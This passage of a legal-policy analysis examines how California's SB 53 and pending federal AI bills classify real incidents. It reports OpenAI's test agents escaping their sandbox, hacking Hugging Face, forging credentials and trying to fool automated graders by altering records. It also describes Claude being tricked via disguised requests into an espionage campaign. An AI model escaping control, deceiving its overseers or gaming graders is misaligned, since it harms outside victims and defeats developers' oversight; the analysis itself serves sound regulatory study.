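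Companies therefore have good protection in court when their methods are stolen, but they seldom have to report the theft. A state will usually learn of it only if the company volunteers the information or somebody files charges.

### Laws that reach smaller harms

Other laws do more about harms from a model that fall below the casualty and dollar thresholds.

Chatbot laws deal directly with risks to children and other vulnerable users. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbot operators to have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide and for referring at-risk users to a crisis service. Someone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

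An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, also in force since January, bars employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against workers or applicants on protected grounds such as race. A single rejected applicant can bring a complaint.

Consumer protection law can apply to AI products even if it doesn't mention AI. In 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarized patients' records for hospitals. The state alleged that the company had made misleading claims about how rarely the software made errors.

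Finally, people can sue for negligence. Megan Garcia did so after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot, killed himself. A federal judge in Florida allowed her negligence claim to proceed in 2025, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 without resolving whether the company had been negligent.

Negligence law could in principle apply to the larger harms that the frontier laws omit, such as a truck bomb built with a model's expert help. The victims would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused their injuries. The developer would argue that the bomber's crime was the real cause. Courts often refuse compensation for purely financial losses, so shops that lost sales in a cyberattack might recover nothing. California has removed one obstacle by barring developers from arguing in their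 defense that the AI acted autonomously.

The claim that other laws cover what these statutes leave out is fairly convincing for discrimination and deceptive advertising, where legislators only had to adapt established rules. It is weaker for a human-directed cyberattack that does $2 billion of damage. Criminal law can punish the attacker and negligence law might compensate some victims, but neither requires the developer to publish a plan for preventing such attacks.

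### The Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024

One early federal bill took a much wider view of threats to a model. Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced the Secure Artificial Intelligence Act in May 2024. It would have set up a national database of AI security and safety incidents, to which companies could report voluntarily, and an AI security center at the National Security Agency. The center would have advised on four kinds of attack:

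- **Data poisoning** corrupts the data from which a model learns.
- **Evasion** alters an input so that a finished model misreads it, as when stickers on a stop sign confuse a self-driving car. (Here it is the attacker who evades the model, whereas in the state laws a model evades human control.)
- **Privacy-based attacks** extract information about the model or its training data.
- **Abuse attacks** plant false information in a source that the model will consult, such as a web page.

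Evasion and abuse can defeat a model without access to its weights, so neither counts as theft or tampering under the enacted state laws. The bill defined a security incident as an event that increased the risk of such manipulation or extraction, and it did not require an injury. It had no computing threshold, so it would have covered a hospital's small diagnostic model as well as the largest chatbots.

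Such a broad definition suits a voluntary database, where a trivial report does little harm. It would work badly in a law with penalties, because people constantly try to manipulate public chatbots. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

### What the July FRONTIER Act would require

The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill closest to the state laws, began in June 2026 as part of a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Seven weeks later, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced that part, which *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the draft's "frontier-oversight core", as a separate bill.

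The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) copies much of the state definition but removes the injury requirement. Unauthorized access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights counts as a critical safety incident, as does loss of control of a model. The company whose engineer took its weights to a rival would have to report the theft to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, even though nobody was hurt.

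This would fix the main weakness in the state laws, but an engineer opening the wrong folder might again count as a reportable incident, as under the July 2025 version of SB 53. "Loss of control" could also be too broad, because the definition section doesn't define the term or exclude tests. If researchers deliberately gave a model a chance to escape from a closed test system and it succeeded, their employer might have to report the experiment.

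The bill's theft entry still covers only weights, so Google would not have had to report Ding's theft. The bill also defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with enough computing power, and its definition of a developer omits the phrase "intends to use". A company on its first large training run could therefore still argue that an early checkpoint doesn't count.

Three other changes in wording would affect what the law covers:

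| Subject | California, New York and Illinois | July FRONTIER Act | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights that the framework must protect | "Unreleased" | "Nonpublic" | Clearly includes the secret weights of a model already on sale |
| Help with weapons | "Expert-level" help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Help that "is not publicly available" with those weapons or a "cyber weapon" | Could include a cyberattack that a person directs throughout |
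| Large developer | More than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Includes start-ups that spend heavily but sell little |

The second change could matter most. A gang's $2 billion cyberattack could count even if a member supervised every step, as long as the model helped write the destructive program and the gang could not have found that help publicly. But the definition section does not define "cyber weapon," so a developer could argue that the term excludes ordinary criminal software.

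The bill would also let the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks, including how they address cybersecurity. These rules could set a minimum level of security, which the state laws do not, or they might only list subjects for frameworks to discuss.

According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a developer's training, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A preliminary order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, unless renewed. This power would help little after a theft, because an order against the developer would not stop a thief from running a copy.

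### Whether state law would survive

Congress can override, or preempt, state law when it acts within its constitutional powers. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order could not itself repeal a state statute. Congress has found preemption difficult even on popular subjects. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* described partisan disagreement over preemption in broad bills to protect children online.

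The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says the clause focuses on laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed but concluded that its "sweeping preemption" made it harmful on balance.

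The sponsors then narrowed the clause, according to a press release posted by Capitol Releases. The July summary says states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. It names the California, New York and Illinois acts as examples of the clause's targets, so the word "new" may not mean that existing laws would survive.

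Most of the other laws in this area would remain. The July bill preserved generally applicable laws, which should include negligence, trade secret and consumer protection law. It also preserved laws that protect minors and rules on how people use AI. Connecticut's frontier section would have a good chance of surviving too, because it only protects whistleblowers.

The federal rule on theft seems broader than the state rules it would replace, because it doesn't require an injury. But Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, pointed out that the state laws would lose their force immediately, while the new system of outside verification would take years to build. Large developers would have had a year after enactment to publish a federal framework, and during that year California might have been unable to enforce its existing framework requirement. The group also objected that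 the clause had no end date, whereas the clause in the June draft would have expired after three years.

A separate Senate draft went further on both federal regulation and preemption of state law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws.

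### The proposals of November and December

The newest bills have moved away from preemption. Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19 and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. Rep. Sara Jacobs' office announced the plan for the SAFE AI Act the same day (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to his release on Targeted News Service.

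Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared the three bills in *The strongest AI bills yet* and found that none would preempt stronger state laws. They called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

| Proposal | Threats and harms it addresses | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Any unauthorized access to weights; loss of control; catastrophic risk as the states define it, with some additions | Overrides state rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports |
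| FRONTIER Act, November revision | Dangerous models, through outside evaluation and a power to block them, but with no binding federal safety standards | Leaves stronger state laws in place |
| MONITOR Act | Dangerous models, through a requirement for approval before release | Leaves stronger state laws in place |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Dangerous models, including ones used only inside the company; AI that improves itself too quickly; unintended actions that harm outsiders | Leaves stronger state laws in place |

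The three recent proposals concentrate on threats from a model, and their most important provisions take effect before any harm occurs. Under a licensing system, the regulator decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so it does not have to wait for 51 casualties before acting. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before even internal use. Those evaluators might hear about a theft before the public did, but their presence would not replace a duty to report it.

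The SAFE AI Act's liability rule could matter most for smaller harms. Hashim and colleagues write that developers would be liable for "unintended actions their models take against third-parties". If a model closed the wrong valve at a chemical plant and killed someone, the rule could help the victim's family, who would not have to prove 50 other casualties. The rule fits stolen weights less well, because a thief who uses a model to attack a hospital intends the attack. Most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

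A rule that preserves only "stronger" state laws might not preserve the states' rules on theft of model weights. Those rules require an injury, so they would be weaker than the revised FRONTIER Act if it keeps the July bill's wording on weights. Losing them would matter little as long as the state still received the reports. The July bill allowed state attorneys general to sign up for them, so California would have had to ask for information that SB 53 now sends it automatically.

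Congress has also considered the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which Sen. Adam Schiff and three other members introduced in July. It would let AI companies share information about distillation and other security threats. The Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026) said the bill included protection against anti-competitive behavior. Sharing information could help one developer warn another about an intruder, but the bill would not require companies to report thefts, so a company could still keep one secret to avoid embarrassment.

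None of the bills is close to passing. The version formally before the House is still the July FRONTIER Act, which includes the preemption clause, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records no action on it since its referral to two committees on July 23. Obernolte, the Republican who introduced it, has not joined Trahan's revision, and the SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

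## Classifying four real incidents

Four incidents made public between November 2025 and October 2026 show what the state definitions do with real facts.

None of the enacted laws was in force in November 2025. California's took effect on January 1, 2026, and Connecticut's frontier section on October 1. The New York and Illinois acts start on January 1, 2027, so any classification under them is hypothetical, but it should usually match the one under California's law. Connecticut's definitions affect only what employees may disclose.

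The developers in all four cases are OpenAI and Anthropic, whose revenue is far above $500 million. It is harder to know whether a particular model passed 10^26 operations, because companies seldom publish the number they used.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents, which take many steps toward a goal on their own, in an environment cut off from the internet, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents gained internet access from July 8. They guessed that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, might have the test answers. Between July 11 and July 13, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and copied credentials, private data and code.

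Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on July 20 and announced this the next day.

In ordinary English this was a loss of control, an evasion of control and a cyberattack, but the statutes use the three terms in different places. The "loss of control" entry in the incident definition requires death or bodily injury. It does not apply here because no injury has come to light, even though OpenAI had clearly lost control of the agents. Its staff did not know the agents had entered another company's systems until a week after the break-in ended. The theft entry does not apply for the same reason, and it also would not cover the code, credentials and data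 that the agents copied from Hugging Face.

The definition of catastrophic risk includes evading control and carrying out a cyberattack. The agents got around the limits on their network access, which fits evading control. They also carried out a cyberattack on another company with nobody directing them. OpenAI had told them to hack, but only within the test.

People can hardly have been supervising the agents during the attack on Hugging Face, because nobody at OpenAI knew about it while it was happening. OpenAI could still argue that there was supervision, because on June 27 an alert led its staff to suspicious activity in an earlier run of the same test, and they decided that the run could continue.

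The conduct therefore qualifies, but the harm was too small, since nothing suggests that Hugging Face lost close to $1 billion. The state could still argue that the incident definition sets no minimum for harm once a catastrophic risk has materialized. Many companies download models from Hugging Face, so a deeper intrusion there could have spread widely.

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet. His statement would not bind a court, but it is a rare official reading of the definition.

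### Whether the agents deceived OpenAI

The deception entry gives the state a better argument, because it does not require anyone to be hurt. The law's exclusion for evaluations applies only to this entry, and only when the developer designed the test to elicit deception, whereas OpenAI's test measured hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described the exclusion too broadly when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

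There is some evidence of deception. OpenAI found that models had tried to convince its automated graders that they had solved tasks honestly, sometimes by erasing or altering their own records. Agents also forged administrator credentials that OpenAI's internal systems accepted. Forging credentials is arguably a deceptive technique aimed at the developer's controls.

OpenAI could answer that a program that grades a test is not a control or a monitor. It reported that the attempts it observed did not affect the logs that ultimately reached its graders and monitors, and that there was little evidence that the models tried to mislead human reviewers. The state could reply that the entry covers deception used "to subvert" controls, whether or not it succeeds, and could point out that the forged credentials worked.

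The deception must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI (2026) called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident", and its technical report warned that attackers would build similar groups of agents. In the company's favor, the model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI also found that models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure with the instructions and tools it uses in ChatGPT. However, catastrophic risk includes risk from developing a model and from the developer's own use of it, and the prototype was running without those instructions and tools.

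The argument for a report under this entry is therefore stronger than Snow's statement suggests, if the models involved were frontier models. OpenAI describes the prototype as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its commercial models, but that description does not establish how much computing went into either model.

If the entry did apply, OpenAI would have had 15 days from discovering the deception to report to California. New York and Illinois would have allowed 72 hours. Counting from the July 19 alert that started OpenAI's main investigation, California's deadline would have been August 3. The state would have gained little from a report by then, because OpenAI had already gone public. A spokesperson also told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED.

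An earlier report could have been more useful. Around May 26, an OpenAI team noticed an agent reaching the internet without permission. If California required reports of every loss of control, and that observation counted as discovery, the deadline would have been about June 10, a month before the break-in. If the June 27 alert counted as discovery instead, the deadline would have been July 12, during the attack. But a wider reporting duty works only if the company recognizes what it is seeing. According to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication with one another in early July.

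OpenAI would have had to report the incident under the loss-of-control entry if it had injured someone, for example if the agents had broken into a hospital's systems and a patient had come to harm. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 also counted loss of control that caused property loss, so Hugging Face's costs might have been enough. Senator Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is probably right, since that bill listed critical failures of a developer's controls, though only if they increased the risk of critical harm.

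Connecticut's definitions fit the attack less well. They leave out evasion of control, and they count a break-in as a cyberattack only if it impairs the integrity or availability of data or a system. The agents mostly copied things, and although they altered a private code repository, the change never reached Hugging Face's products. If the section had been in force in July, an employee would have found it harder to show that the danger came from a catastrophic risk under Connecticut's definition.

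California's other duties could still matter. The law firm O'Melveny describes a duty to report regularly on the risks of internal use, which fits an internal prototype well, and OpenAI also had to follow its own frontier AI framework.

### Cathedral's intrusion at Anthropic

*AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes how agents run by Cathedral, a security start-up, entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software. Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), which draws on a Washington Post story, lists meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages among the data they reached. Anthropic said its source code, model weights and users' conversations with Claude were not compromised. It also said its monitoring had caught some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it blocked Cathedral's access the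 same day.

The California law and Connecticut's frontier section were both in force by late October, when the story became public. The theft entry does not apply in California because nobody accessed any model weights, and the result would be the same in New York and Illinois.

Because AI agents carried out the intrusion, it could also count as a threat from a model. If the agents ran on a frontier model, its developer would have to consider whether the model had carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The answer would depend on how closely Cathedral's staff watched the agents after starting them, but the harm was far too small for the answer to matter.

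Anthropic and Cathedral also disagree about permission. Anthropic said Cathedral had broken the rules of its bug-bounty program, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards. Under Connecticut's definition of a cyberattack, a tester who breaks a program's rules can count as unauthorized. But the definition also requires impairment of data or systems, and reading somebody's messages impairs neither, so the intrusion would not qualify.

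Anthropic would have to report an incident like this one as theft only if, unlike here, the agents reached a frontier model's weights and someone was injured as a result.

The ban on false statements applies even without an injury, but there is no sign that Anthropic misled anyone. State data breach laws are separate, and whether they apply depends on which personal details the agents accessed.

### The recording device at OpenAI

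On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. According to the Justice Department's account, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), an OpenAI engineer had installed it about two days earlier and had no authority to enter the room. The FBI arrested him on October 9, and prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that officials believe he wanted to capture sensitive discussions of the company's technology. He is presumed innocent, and Bot Mutiny reports that his defense has asked the public to withhold judgment. TechSpot reported in October that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights.

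California's law was in force throughout. Connecticut's frontier section took effect the day after OpenAI found the device, but before the arrest.

Even if every allegation is true, this is not a critical safety incident. The entry on model weights does not cover conversations, even if a rival or a foreign government might pay a lot for a recording. The other entries do not apply because no model caused any harm. The New York and Illinois acts would give the same result.

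The law does not require a company to explain in its framework how it protects its meetings. But if OpenAI had promised in its framework to use particular controls on who could enter executive areas, failing to apply them could violate the law.

The answer would change only if the recording led to something else. If an executive read out a password in the room, a thief later used it to copy a frontier model's weights, and someone died in an attack carried out with the copy, the developer would have to report the theft. The recording by itself would still not be an incident.

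The public learned of the device because prosecutors filed charges. If OpenAI had quietly dismissed the engineer, the state's AI law would not have required it to tell anyone.

### The espionage campaign that used Claude

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that hackers had used its Claude models to spy on organizations. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Claude handled 80% to 90% of the operational work, while human operators provided "strategic oversight". Anthropic attributed the campaign to a well-resourced, state-sponsored group in China. The hackers targeted roughly 30 organizations, according to Axios' *Fortune 500 scrambles after Anthropic's warning of automated cyberattacks* (2025).

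No state's frontier law was in force yet, so the announcement was voluntary.

The hackers accessed Claude as customers and did not need its weights, which rules out theft. Claude did what its users wanted, so it did not evade their control. It did work around Anthropic's restrictions, but only because the hackers had disguised their requests as security tests. The remaining category is a cyberattack, which counts only if the model carried it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

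Claude's share of the work is weak evidence on this point, because a manager may do 10% of a project's work and still make every important decision. What the people decided and how much they understood are what matter. Seceon's *The First AI-Orchestrated Cyber Espionage Campaign*, a security vendor's summary, reports that during data collection people approved only the final scope of what to take.

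The state could argue that one approval at the end is too little oversight. Seceon says Claude made thousands of requests per second at its peak, so nobody could have followed its activity as it happened. For most of an intrusion, the hackers may have supervised Claude no more than someone who starts a model and goes to bed.

Anthropic has the better argument. Choosing what to steal is among the most important decisions in an espionage operation, and a person who refuses approval can prevent the theft. The definition also covers only attacks with no meaningful oversight, intervention or supervision, and on these facts the campaign probably had some. The answer could differ between victims if the hackers reviewed some intrusions carefully and ignored others.

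The amount of human oversight would not have mattered under the July 2025 version of SB 53, or under the pending Michigan and Illinois bills that also cover attacks a model assists in.

The size of the loss would be a second obstacle. Even if all 30 intrusions counted as one incident, the losses would have to average more than $33 million per organization to exceed $1 billion. If each intrusion were a separate incident, a single victim would have to lose more than $1 billion. Stolen information is also hard to value. Connecticut's definition of a cyberattack would probably exclude merely copying information. However, Seceon says Claude also created hidden ways back into the victims' systems, which might impair the systems' integrity.

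Two facts would therefore have to change before the campaign became reportable as a catastrophic cyberattack. The hackers would have to leave Claude to choose and take the data by itself, and a single incident would have to do more than $1 billion in damage. (If harm above the threshold is unnecessary once the risk has materialized, the first change might be enough.)

The campaign probably matters more for planning than for reporting. After it, a large developer could not easily call a largely automated attack on dozens of organizations unforeseeable, though a developer might have called one speculative before. A framework that ignored the danger would therefore be hard to defend.

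### Results

| Incident | Laws in force | Reportable in California? | New York and Illinois (hypothetical) | Connecticut's definitions | What would change California's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | California | No, according to a state official; arguably yes as deception of the developer | Same as California | Hypothetical: evasion does not count, and "cyberattack" is doubtful | One injury caused by the loss of control |
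| Cathedral's intrusion at Anthropic, reported October 2026 | California and Connecticut | No | No | Not a cyberattack, because the agents only read or copied data | Access to weights that results in an injury |
| Recording device at OpenAI, September to October 2026 | California; Connecticut from October 1 | No | No | No theft of weights and no harm from a model | A later theft of weights that results in an injury |
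| Espionage campaign using Claude, reported November 2025 | None | Hypothetical: probably not | Probably not | Hypothetical: copying alone is not a cyberattack | No meaningful human oversight, and probably more than $1 billion in damage |

### Reports and enforcement under SB 53 so far

Like the Hugging Face attack, other recent incidents seem to fall outside California's reporting rule. Mission Local says SB 53 also did not cover cases in which models from Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, or a May incident, reported by Reuters, in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

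That is a fair description of the text, but it leaves legislators with little information. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A lack of reports could mean that nothing reportable has happened, or that a company has missed or hidden something.

Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. Because he enforces SB 53, he could examine whether OpenAI followed its framework and described its risks honestly, even if the company had no incident to report. No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known.

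A second accusation is that OpenAI failed to publish risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, that the accusation came from the Midas Project, a watchdog group. If OpenAI made that promise in its framework and broke it, the state could seek a penalty. This would be much easier to prove than most incidents, since the state could check whether the documents are on the company's website. But the Midas Project is a critic of OpenAI, and no court or agency has upheld its accusation.

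In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The company's leaders had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier.

Beginning January 1, 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce summaries of incident reports. The state's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on definitions by the same date. The attorney general must also begin a yearly summary of whistleblowers' reports, which may reveal concerns that never met the incident definition.

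The summaries may contain little information if the state continues to read the threshold as Snow did. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53's purpose as generating evidence about AI risks for future policy. It treats how to sort incident information as a choice California still has to make, and says the state will need to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. The office could start by publishing guidance on the deception entry, including whether tricking an automated grader counts and when a test is "designed to elicit" deception. Developers would then know, without waiting for the legislature to change the law, whether they must report the next case like Hugging Face's.
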